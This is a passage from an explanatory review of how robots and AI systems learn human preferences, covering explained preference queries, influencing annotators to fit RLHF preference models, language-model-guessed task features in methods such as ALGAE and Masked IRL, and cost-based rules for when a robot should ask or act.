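In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method eventually made the learned reward worse, but real participants did better with explanations than without. This is probably because a simulated person can weigh all four features in every answer, so telling it to ignore three of them loses information. Real people find it difficult to judge four features at once, so a clearer answer about one may be worth the lost information. The study also ended after ten queries per task, which left little time for any long-term harm to appear.

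### How narrow questions can hurt later

The harm arises because the answers don't show how people trade one feature off against another. Someone who considers only the laptop will choose the path that passes farther from it. The robot can't learn from that choice how much tilting of the cup they would accept for another 10 cm of distance from the laptop. When the simulated demonstrations had neglected one feature, explained queries improved the reward quickly at first but then made it worse.

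In Merker and colleagues' model, the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.8 for keeping the cup level and 0.6 for distance from the laptop, and the robot has learned the right weight for the cup from demonstrations that taught it nothing about distance. If every answer favours the wider path, a higher weight on distance always fits the answers a little better. If the estimate for distance climbs to 0.9, the weight on the cup can be at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The robot then gives distance from the laptop about twice as much weight as keeping the cup level, even though none of the answers were about the cup.

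Some participants noticed the same gap. One wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features rather than be confined to one. Others welcomed the guidance, and one said a hint about where the robot was unsure made teaching easier.

Merker and colleagues suggest naming more features as the robot learns the person's preferences about the first ones, but warn that changing the instructions partway through could make the queries harder again. It might be enough to end with a few unexplained pairs that trade the neglected feature off against a well-taught one, such as a wide path with some tilt and a narrow path with none. The robot would learn from the explained queries what the person wants from the neglected feature, and from the unexplained ones how much it matters.

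### Revealing a preference or shaping one

A single answer doesn't show whether an explanation revealed a preference or shaped it. The person may have already had the preference and just needed a reminder, or they may have had no view until the robot named the feature, and then formed one because the question seemed to call for it.

Merker's study didn't test this, because the researchers had assigned a preference for every feature the robot asked about. Its interface would also have made indifference hard to express, since it offered only "Prefer A" and "Prefer B". An indifferent person who chose at random would give inconsistent answers, and the robot could eventually infer that the feature doesn't matter. But if they took the question as a hint that the laptop matters, they might choose the wider path every time.

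Bıyık and colleagues partly remedy this by adding an "About Equal" option. With the setting they used, their model predicts that people will choose it 46% of the time when the paths are equally good and 22% of the time when one is better by 2 points. A run of "About Equal" answers to pairs of paths whose distances from the laptop differ widely would be good evidence of indifference to that distance.

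The robot can also check whether an answer reflects a genuine preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose that a genuine preference should be stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the person chooses and fit with their related attitudes. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion while answering. Their paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements.

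Many chatbot ratings fail such tests. In one dataset, someone rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, someone gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harmfulness rating of 100, but gave a reworded version with the same meaning a 0. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

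That last figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and judging harm is harder than judging whether a cup is upright. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. A wish not to spill coffee on a laptop should pass all these tests, whereas a preference for 30 cm of clearance over 20 cm might not.

A robot could apply the tests by repeating just a few queries on another day, some without the explanation. If someone chooses the wider path only when the robot mentions the laptop, the explanation may have created the preference or reminded them of one they already had. To find out which, the robot could ask them afterwards whether they would like it to keep the extra distance even when nobody is thinking about it.

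Consistency doesn't guarantee that the robot has understood the answer. Participants in Merker's earlier study interpreted the robot's request in two different ways, and either interpretation could produce consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "helpful", which might mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. They recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect such differences.

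### Training people to fit the model

Merker uses explanations to tell people which feature to compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to change how people turn their wishes into a choice, so that their answers fit the formula the learner assumes. The 2026 revision adds two follow-up experiments.

Learners can assume different rules about how people compare two short stretches of behaviour. The most common assumption is that people add up the rewards along each path, which the researchers call partial return. Another is that they judge by regret, which is how much each path loses compared with the best possible decisions. Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and earns 50 for arriving:

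| Path | Points so far | Most it can still earn | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins but heads away | −1 | 42 | 41 | 4 |
| Collects nothing but heads for the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

Someone who goes by points so far chooses the coins with probability 0.88, while someone who goes by regret chooses the path towards the destination with probability 0.98. A learner that assumes the second person also goes by points so far could infer that they dislike coins.

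The researchers taught every participant the points in a game like this one. In the first experiment, they displayed each path's points so far or its regret next to it. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of these numbers and use it to choose. In the third, they only changed the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for points so far, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule, including a follow-up in which people trained in one game and then made choices in another:

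| What the researchers did | Target rule | People per group | Matching choices, control group | Matching choices, influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | Points so far | About 40 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the numbers | Regret | About 40 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Points so far | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Reworded the question | Points so far | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
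| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Trained people in another game | Points so far | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people in another game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but designers can do this only when they already know the reward. Training also worked well within the same game. In a different game, it worked only for the points-so-far measure, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and participants said they found it harder to focus. Rewording the question moved people moderately towards the points-so-far measure (p = 0.016) and had no clear effect on regret.

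The p-values make the results for training and rewording look more certain than they are. The tests treat several hundred choices as independent, although only nine or ten people per group made them. In the rewording experiment, the researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for doing poorly on checks of attention and understanding.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In the other follow-up, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to judge each path by the points it earned and where the vehicle ended up, rather than by the decisions. The new question had no significant effect on how well people's choices fitted this rule, but it significantly improved their fit with regret.

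### For and against such influence

The argument for deliberately influencing people's answers is that some influence is unavoidable, because every question has some wording and every interface shows some things and not others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people answered differently when they believed their answers would train an AI system. If designers will influence people anyway, they may as well do it so that the learner interprets the answers correctly. Getting people to answer by a simple rule may also reduce the data needed or allow a faster algorithm.

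People's answers can also reveal different things depending on the rule they use. Someone judging by points so far would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while someone judging by regret would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner would learn more from both kinds of answer than from either alone.

In most of the experiments, the influenced choices also led to better learned behaviour. In the exception, training people to judge by points so far made their choices fit that rule more closely, raising the match from 54% to 76%, but the learner did worse with their choices than with the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the rule. Adding the same number of points to every step changes the totals of two equally long paths by the same amount, so the learner can't detect the addition from choices between them. In most of the pairs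 in the experiment, the two paths were equally long. Yet the extra points can determine whether the vehicle hurries to its destination or drives around forever.

People can follow a rule they have learned without fully agreeing with it, so their answers may not express their own judgement. On a scale where 7 means "always agreed", people who had learned to judge by points so far rated their agreement with that rule at an average of 4.2, while those who had learned to judge by regret rated theirs at 6.3. In the follow-up with a new game, 86% of choices matched the points rule, although people's agreement with it averaged only 4.8. An agent that learned from these choices would take them as evidence of what people wanted, and the close fit would hide the disagreement.

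The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't confirm that the preferences stay the same, because participants had none of their own about the vehicle. An owner who has practised judging a robot by its next few seconds might start to care less about where it ends up.

Whether this kind of training is legitimate depends on why the answers count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who judge a chatbot's replies. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review, provide independent evidence, or have the authority to decide. Training these people, correcting them and dropping those who disagree makes sense if they are extending the designers' judgement, but if they speak for the public, it removes the independence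 that makes their answers count.

Coyne writes about people who work on chatbots used by the public, but the distinction also applies to household robots. The owner makes the final decision about how the robot should carry their coffee, and isn't standing in for its designers. It is fair for the designers to explain how the robot will interpret an answer, or to point out a feature it hasn't learned about. Training the owner to choose by a rule they only half agree with is harder to justify.

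It may also be unnecessary, because a designer could often get a better fit by changing the rule the learner assumes. In the four experiments in the table, the control groups' choices matched regret 56% to 73% of the time and points so far only 49% to 60%. Regret is harder to learn from, because the learner has to estimate the best possible behaviour for every reward it considers, but the computer does that extra work instead of the owner.

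## Letting a language model guess what matters

Questions take up the owner's time, and nearly everyone would answer many of them the same way. For example, hardly anybody wants a robot to carry hot coffee over a laptop. Language models learn from text in which people discuss such preferences, so they can often name the features that matter in a task before the owner says anything. Merker and colleagues rely on this when they use GPT-5.2 to drop features that a typical person would not consider necessary.

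Other systems use a language model to infer an unstated preference from the owner's behaviour, or to fill in the missing details of a vague command. The model then supplies some of what the owner would otherwise have to specify, so it matters how often it guesses right and what happens to owners whose preferences it guesses wrong.

### Explaining a change in behaviour

Suppose an owner teaching a robot to throw away a can steers it straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The instruction is the same both times, so something the owner hasn't mentioned must explain the detour. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 guess the unstated reason.

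The system looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the user behaved differently for no reason given in the instruction. It prompts a language model with the similarities and differences between the two scenes and the fact that the user's behavior changed, and the model lists likely preferences with a probability for each. The system takes the most probable preference, such as "avoid electronics", and prompts the model to list the features of the scene that matter to someone with that preference. The robot then learns from images that show only those features.

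If the model is unsure, the robot asks the owner instead. It measures the uncertainty by entropy, as in the choice of preference queries, but over any number of proposals:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to each proposal

The robot goes ahead if H is below 1.0 and asks otherwise. Suppose the model proposes these preferences:

| Proposals | Entropy in bits | What the robot does |
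|---|---|---|
| Avoid electronics (0.85), avoid sharp tools (0.10), avoid heavy objects (0.05) | 0.75 | Avoids electronics |
| Four possible favourite foods (0.25 each) | 2.00 | Asks the owner |

Entropy is an imperfect measure of when the robot should ask. Two proposals at 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97, so the robot would go ahead with a guess that has a 40% chance of being wrong. One proposal at 0.8 and four at 0.05 have an entropy of 1.12, so the robot would ask, even though its best guess is more likely to be right. The language model also writes these probabilities itself, and nothing ensures that proposals it rates at 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

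Peng and colleagues simulated nine scenarios with widely shared preferences, such as avoiding hot objects. Robots that used the guessed preference tended to succeed more often than those that had only the instruction, but the difference was significant in only four scenarios. A real four-legged robot needed only demonstrations of avoiding a drill to avoid a laptop too. Entropy was higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, so the robot would ask about those.

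Twelve people then described personal preferences in their own words and found that this took much less effort than editing a list of relevant features (p < 0.001). Robots that learned from these descriptions did better than robots that relied on the language model alone. But Peng and colleagues scored the robots against the lists the same people had edited by hand. The pilot for the 2023 user study had found that people are bad at making such lists, so the scores may not reflect what the participants wanted.

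### Finding the missing feature

The owner's behaviour can also reveal that the robot's list of features is incomplete. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use this in a method called ALGAE, which repeats four steps:

1. The robot computes the best path under its current reward function.
2. GPT-4o compares this path with the owner's demonstration and names one feature that would explain the difference.
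3. GPT-4o writes code that computes the feature from the robot's raw measurements.
4. The robot relearns the weights of all its features from the demonstrations.

Suppose a robot moving a cup initially measures only the cup's distance from its destination. Its best path runs straight over a laptop, but the path its owner demonstrated goes around it. The language model therefore proposes "distance to laptop" and writes a function that measures it. The robot stops adding measures once its best path is close enough to the demonstration.

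The language model proposes the features, and the demonstrations set their weights, including whether being near the laptop is good or bad. An owner who wants the cup close to the laptop can therefore still teach the robot this. But if the model leaves out a feature the owner cares about, no number of demonstrations can give that feature a weight.

The researchers tested ALGAE with one feature missing at a time. The table shows normalized reward when the destination had moved since training. One alternative had the language model propose all the features and their weights at once, and another learned a reward from raw positions without a list of features.

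| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposes everything at once | Learned from raw positions | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a stove (small grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Distance to the laptop (robot arm) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table (robot arm) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Uprightness of the cup (robot arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to a person (robot arm) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

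With so few demonstrations, learning from raw positions did about as well as picking a path at random. The language model alone did much better, but it tended to list distances to everything in the scene. Comparing the robot's path with the owner's gave the model a basis for picking one feature, which helped in every case except when the feature was distance to a person.

The researchers' stopping rule measured closeness to the demonstration using the true features, which a robot at home would not have. Peng and colleagues also point out that ALGAE works only where the language model's assumptions match the behaviour the owner wants.

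### Filling in a vague command

ALGAE learns only from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (inverse reinforcement learning), a November 2025 paper by Hwang and colleagues, combines a demonstration with a short command. A path that bends around a laptop fits many preferences, and the command "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, but together they may make clear what the person wants.

GPT-5 receives a description of the scene, the command, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The shortest path stands in for what someone with no particular preference would do. The prompt asks how the demonstration differs from it, and which object the person therefore had in mind. Suppose the two paths compare like this:

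| Closest distance | Shortest path | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| To the laptop | 10 cm | 40 cm |
| To the person | 60 cm | 55 cm |
| Above the table | 20 cm | 20 cm |

Only the distance to the laptop has grown, so the model should return "Stay away from the laptop". If the arm had also risen well above the table, the model could return a second command about the table, and the robot would train on both. The method can also complete a command that names only an object, turning "Table" into "Stay close to the table" if the demonstration runs lower than the shortest path.

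This comparison treats every detour as deliberate, so, like the variance test, it can mistake a habit for a preference. It can also miss a real preference when the shortest path already keeps well clear of the laptop, because a person who wants to stay away from the laptop then has no reason to make a detour.

### A mask over 19 numbers

The robot describes each moment of a path with 19 numbers: three for the position of its gripper, nine for the gripper's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network turns these numbers and the command into a reward. The network can easily learn to rely on the wrong numbers. If the person stood to the left of the laptop in every demonstration, for example, the network might learn to avoid the space to the person's right.

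To prevent this, GPT-4o reads the clarified command and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Hwang and colleagues call the result a mask. For "Stay away from the laptop", a good mask has a 1 for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and a 0 for everything else.

The simplest way to use the mask would be to set every irrelevant number to zero before the network sees it. Hwang and colleagues instead leave the numbers in and add a penalty to the training loss:

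L = L_demo + λ · L_mask

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

L_demo is small when the reward explains the demonstrations well. In L_mask, the sums run over the moments s of a path and over the 19 numbers j, mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and r is the reward given the command. The change is a random amount between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for relevant numbers, so L_mask penalizes the network only when changing an irrelevant number changes its reward.

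| Number changed | Mask | Reward before | Reward after | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's position, left to right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Person's position, left to right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Table's height | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In this example, training would push the network to stop using the person's position but would leave its use of the laptop's position alone.

### Why the penalty survives wrong masks

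Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant. If the system sets the position inputs to zero, the network has no information about where the laptop is, and no demonstration can teach it to avoid the laptop. With the penalty, using the laptop's position adds to the loss but remains possible. If the demonstrations can't be explained without that position, using it still lowers the total loss, so the network learns to use it.

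In a simplified case, the reward depends on a wrongly masked number through a single weight w, whose correct value is 1. The demonstrations contribute a loss of c(w − 1)², where c is larger the more clearly they reveal the weight. The random change averages 0.5, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.5|w|. The total loss is lowest at w = 1 − 0.25/c, or at w = 0 if that value is negative.

| Evidence in the demonstrations | Weight with the number set to zero | Weight with the penalty |
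|---|---|---|
| Strong (c = 2) | 0 | 0.875 |
| Moderate (c = 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak (c = 0.2) | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes the language model's judgement a default that the owner's behaviour can override. It still removes coincidences, such as the person's position in the earlier example, if the demonstrations support them only weakly. The robot also needs the mask only during training, whereas a system that sets numbers to zero needs a correct mask for every new command.

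### What Masked IRL achieved

Hwang and colleagues simulated an arm handing over a mug, with five features that a person might like, dislike or ignore. Excluding the preference that ignores all five, that gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. They trained one network on 40 of these, adapted it to 30 new ones, and measured how often it ranked two paths correctly.

A standard method that gave the network the command but used no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. When the masks were perfect, both ways of using them beat this method. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still worked, but setting numbers to zero did poorly, especially with more demonstrations.

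The test of vague commands covered six preferences, for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The language model's clarified commands included the right one 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the command left out the object and half the time when it left out the direction, so the model clearly learned something from the demonstrations.

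The masks improved too:

| Command given to GPT-4o | Marked relevant and really relevant (precision) | Relevant numbers found (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

F1 combines precision and recall into a single score of at most 1. If six of the 19 numbers mattered, a mask that kept all 19 would score 0.48. Clarifying raised precision a lot but slightly lowered recall. This is probably because a vague "Stay away" leads the model to keep several objects just in case, while a wrong clarification, such as "Stay away from the table", leads it to drop the laptop. Leaving out a relevant number does more harm than keeping an irrelevant one, so a confident but wrong clarification can be worse than leaving the instruction vague.

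GPT-5 suggested only 1.12 readings per command on average, so it nearly always gave just one. The test also made the clarifications look slightly better than they were, because the researchers ran them five times and trained the robot on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers.

Two experts also guided a real robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Compared with the standard method, Masked IRL cut the reward the robot lost through bad choices by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's masks. Better masks would therefore help, but GPT-4o's already provide about three quarters of the benefit.

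### Later systems that edit and generalize

Masked IRL starts from a fixed set of numbers and selects which to ignore, while ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses spoken or typed corrections to add features, remove them and make them more general. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX might add a feature for distance to the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics and remove a feature for a bowl that no longer seems to matter.

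When corrections in a simulated kitchen and a similar grid of dangerous terrain required all three kinds of edit, FLEX earned a normalized reward of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for ALGAE, 0.83 for a method that listed everything and removed what seemed irrelevant, and 0.78 for a single request to rewrite the list. Over 105 separate trials, GPT-4o made mistakes in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalizations and 3.8% of removals. If these mistakes were independent, about one in six corrections requiring all three edits would contain at least one mistake.

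The researchers decided what counted as a mistake. When the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", they treated widening "stove" to every heat source as the right edit in several scenarios. Most people would probably agree, but someone who keeps a kettle that is never on might mean only the stove.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm over five rounds in which the objects changed. They rated FLEX better than ALGAE at understanding their intent (p = 0.006). But the researchers had assigned the participants' preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and these were the kind a language model would predict.

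Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) take a similar step in *GIFT*, but without a correction. GPT-4o compares a person's demonstrations with paths that person didn't prefer, and summarizes the purpose in a phrase. If someone has packed a paintbrush, it might infer "pack art supplies", and then match modelling clay to the paintbrush but not a toothbrush. This method predicted which of two paths a person would prefer about 20% better than the next best method when the task was packing a bag or filling a drawer, and about 7% better when the task was carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill.

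The phrase can be too broad or too narrow. The same paintbrush fits "set aside painting supplies", which leaves out the clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model varies unpredictably in how general a purpose it infers, and that their robot has no way to hold back when it is unsure.

Both 2026 systems use GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with masks and code, but it would have no more information about a new owner than GPT-4o does.

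### Typical and individual preferences

GIFT's test of storing valuables illustrates that a better model would still guess wrong for some people. The robot was supposed to put away a diamond ring, an iPad and a laptop, and leave a paper ring where it was. That is right for most people, but the paper ring may be the most valuable thing on the table to a parent whose child made it.

Suppose 90% of owners want coffee kept away from laptops and the rest don't mind. Without information about the individual, even a perfect model of people in general is wrong about one owner in ten. Few owners are typical in every respect. If a task has ten features and 90% of owners hold the usual view on each, independently of the others, only about 35% of owners (0.9¹⁰) hold the usual view on all ten.

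What a language model treats as typical may not even be what most owners want. Peng and colleagues note that internet text is not a representative sample of human preferences worldwide. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

Experiments that compare models with people give mixed results. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested how language models place concepts on a scale between two extremes. The best model from each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's judgements, and one model examined more closely captured the average judgement well. But an average can hide disagreement. If half of all owners rate the importance of a mug's material at 100 out of 100 and the other half rate it at 0, a model that rates it at 50 matches the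 average but none of the owners.

In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025), people and a language model judged whether a record of an earlier task was relevant to a new one. People found 152 of 200 records irrelevant, and the model agreed on 89.5% of those. Overall agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.178 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that the model marked as relevant only about a quarter of the 48 records that people did. The model required a close match, while people often counted a record as relevant because part of the old procedure would be useful.

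That experiment was about past procedures, not features of a robot's task, so a model might not be as strict about features. If it were, systems that delete whatever the model labels irrelevant would have a problem. An owner can eventually correct a robot that considers too many features by giving more demonstrations, but if the robot has deleted the feature the owner cares about, no demonstration can teach it that feature. This is another reason to prefer a penalty like the one in Masked IRL, which lets an owner with unusual preferences overrule the model with enough evidence.

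### When to ask and when to guess

The other remedy is to ask the owner. Masked IRL and GIFT don't include this step, and the entropy test triggers a question whenever the model is uncertain, even if a mistake wouldn't matter. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compare the expected results of acting now and asking first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea back to Horvitz's principles for computer interfaces, which called for weighing the downsides of asking a question.

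Suppose a good result is worth 50 points, a question costs the owner 1 point, and the answer settles the matter:

| What the robot doesn't know | Chance that its best guess is right | Entropy in bits | Result if wrong | Acting now | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four mugs the owner likes best | 25% | 2.00 | 49 | 49.25 | 49 |
| Whether to keep coffee away from the laptop | 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 45 | 49 |

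The robot should just pick a mug but ask about the laptop. An entropy threshold of 1.0 would have it do the reverse.

To estimate these values, the method has a language model propose several things the user might want, weigh them, and simulate how the user would answer and how good the result would be. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. The method then often skipped the clarifying question, since a correction would provide just as much information. That would be sensible when a mistake is easy to fix, such as bringing the wrong mug, but not when it does damage, such as spilling coffee on a laptop.

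Ordinary reasoning models were worse at deciding when to ask. They asked fewer questions as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer. This may be because longer reasoning produces a convincing case for one interpretation, which the model then treats as settled.

Weighing the value of a question doesn't fully protect the unusual owner, because the language model also generates the possibilities and estimates how bad a mistake would be. If it never lists an apple allergy as a possibility, the estimated value of asking about apples is zero. The users in these tests were also language models, so their preferences may have been easier for a language model to predict than real people's.

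These users also always had something definite in mind. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often don't, and that an agent should help them form a preference through questions, examples and explanations. In one conversation about a dress, the agent records "no strong preference" for the length, sleeves, closure, budget and other details. A shopper who doesn't mind will be happy with a typical dress, but one who has never thought about sleeves may need to see two dresses before she can say which she prefers.

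## Changing the agent's behaviour on incomplete answers

After an owner says that a mug's material doesn't matter, the robot still has to learn to fetch the glass one. Peng and colleagues teach it with data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by changing features that should not affect the right behaviour.

### Copying one demonstration

The system copies the owner's demonstration once for every value of the irrelevant feature. An image editor redraws the object in each picture, while the actions stay unchanged. The system then fine-tunes the policy on the original and the copies, so that the policy learns to act the same way whatever the feature's value. If the robot still fails, the owner gives another demonstration and the cycle starts again.

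A demonstration in 2D Navigation has 20 steps, and the goal can have four colours. If colour is irrelevant, one demonstration becomes four, or 80 pairs of a picture and an action. The numbers grow quickly when there are more values or when the owner clears several features at once and the system combines them:

| What the owner calls irrelevant | Versions of one demonstration |
|---|---|
| Colour of the goal in 2D Navigation | 4 |
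| Colour of one object in VIMA | 81 |
| Colour and shape of one object in VIMA | 81 × 29 = 2,349 |
| Colours of two objects in VIMA | 81 × 81 = 6,561 |
| Colours and shapes of two objects in VIMA | 2,349 × 2,349 ≈ 5.5 million |

In the MIT EECS article, the lead researcher says she would like to demonstrate with just one mug instead of 30,000.

The robot learns nothing new about how to move from the copies. This hardly matters in VIMA, where an action is a high-level command to pick something up at one place and put it down at another, and the command is the same for a flower as for a pan. But a real gripper has to hold a wide bowl differently from a mug. Even if an owner truthfully said that any shape of vessel would do, the robot would still learn the wrong grip from the copies. The system therefore needs information about whether a feature should affect the robot's movements, as well as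 whether the owner minds which value it has.

### How much accurate answers help

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of deciding what to vary in the copies:

| Condition | What the system varied |
|---|---|
| No feedback | All possible features, at random |
| Unaided users | The right feature as often as participants had named it after seeing only the failure, and otherwise a random one |
| Users with counterfactuals | The same, at the higher rate participants reached with counterfactual demonstrations |
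| Perfect feedback | Always the right feature |

They then tested each fine-tuned policy on ten new tasks. More accurate feedback led to more efficient learning. In all three environments, the robot learned faster with counterfactual feedback than with random copies or unaided users' feedback.

The two middle conditions are simulations based on real participants' accuracy, so no policy in this comparison learned from an actual person's answers. The comparison also covered only changes that were irrelevant to the goal, so a wrong answer only wasted copies on the wrong feature. The results show the benefit of right answers, but they don't cover the most harmful kind of mistake, which is teaching the robot to ignore something the user cares about.

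### What a wrong answer costs

That mistake may be fairly common. In the user study, participants caught a relevant change 79% of the time. Suppose that they also correctly clear 90% of irrelevant changes (an assumed figure, since the researchers don't report this one) and that half of all changed features are relevant. For 200 changed features, the answers would be:

| | Called relevant | Called irrelevant |
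|---|---|---|
| 100 relevant features | 79 | 21 |
| 100 irrelevant features | 10 | 90 |

Of the 111 features that people call irrelevant, 21 (about 19%) are relevant. This share falls to about 6% if only a fifth of the changed features are relevant, and rises to about 48% if four fifths are.

Whether 19% is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot is wrong. Suppose that a question costs the owner 1 unit of trouble. If the robot keeps its old behaviour and leaves the glass mug alone, the owner has to fetch it, which costs 3 units. If the robot asks again, it generalizes only when the owner repeats that the feature is irrelevant, and otherwise keeps the old behaviour. Assume that the second answer is as accurate as the first and independent of it. The expected costs are then:

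| If the robot wrongly generalizes | Act on the first answer | Ask again | Keep the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It brings the wrong mug (2 units) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| It breaks something (20 units) | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| It burns someone (100 units) | 18.9 | 5.7 | 3 |

With these figures, the robot should act at once if a mistake would do less than about 11 units of harm, ask again if it would do between 11 and 33, and keep its old behaviour if it would do more. Even two matching answers leave a 5% chance of error, which is too high when the mistake could burn someone.

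An owner who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, so the independence assumption overstates the value of repeating it. If the owner does misunderstand again, the robot has used up a unit of the owner's patience and learned nothing. It would be better to ask in another form, for example by showing the owner a red mug and asking whether it would do.

An agent can also choose when to ask. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that assigns a penalty to interrupting the person. The penalty is highest just after the robot has asked something, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the current penalty. A robot that is unsure about an answer on mugs could leave the glass one alone for now and ask about it later.

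Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives a robot's choice between executing, questioning and refusing an instruction from a table of losses. Leaving out instructions that the robot is unable to carry out, the table is:

| Robot's action | Instruction is clear | Instruction is ambiguous | Instruction is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, executing it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p) and asking has an expected loss of p, so the robot should execute only if p is above 5/6, or 83%. If the instruction is otherwise unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19, or 95%. In the example above, an owner's "irrelevant" is right 81% of the time, which is just below the first threshold and well below the second.

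Derner estimated the probabilities by sampling a language model's judgement ten times and combining the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. On household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the loss for each mistake. The method chose to execute none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In new kinds of workplace, it was significantly better in half of the comparisons and never significantly worse. The tests covered only decisions about written instructions, and no robot acted on them.

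*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) describes a robot that has failed and must either repair the problem as it sees fit or ask a person, who gives the right answer 80% of the time. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong one adds 10. If asking also carries a penalty of 1, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. That threshold falls to 59% when the penalty for asking is 3, and to 24% when it is 6. At 10, the robot should never ask.

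The six vision-language models they tested did not behave like this. The cost of a question hardly affected how often the models asked, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The researchers also varied the prompt for six pairings of a model with a type of failure. In three pairings, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list of answers to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the rule for asking on measured accuracy and stated costs. Designers can likewise measure how often owners wrongly call a feature irrelevant and use that rate in place of the assumed figures above.

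### When "irrelevant" is too coarse

An owner may accept a blue mug or a green one but not a red one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent this, because it treats either one value or all values as acceptable. If there are four colours and the demonstration uses a blue mug, eight sets of acceptable colours include blue, but the owner's answer can express only two of them.

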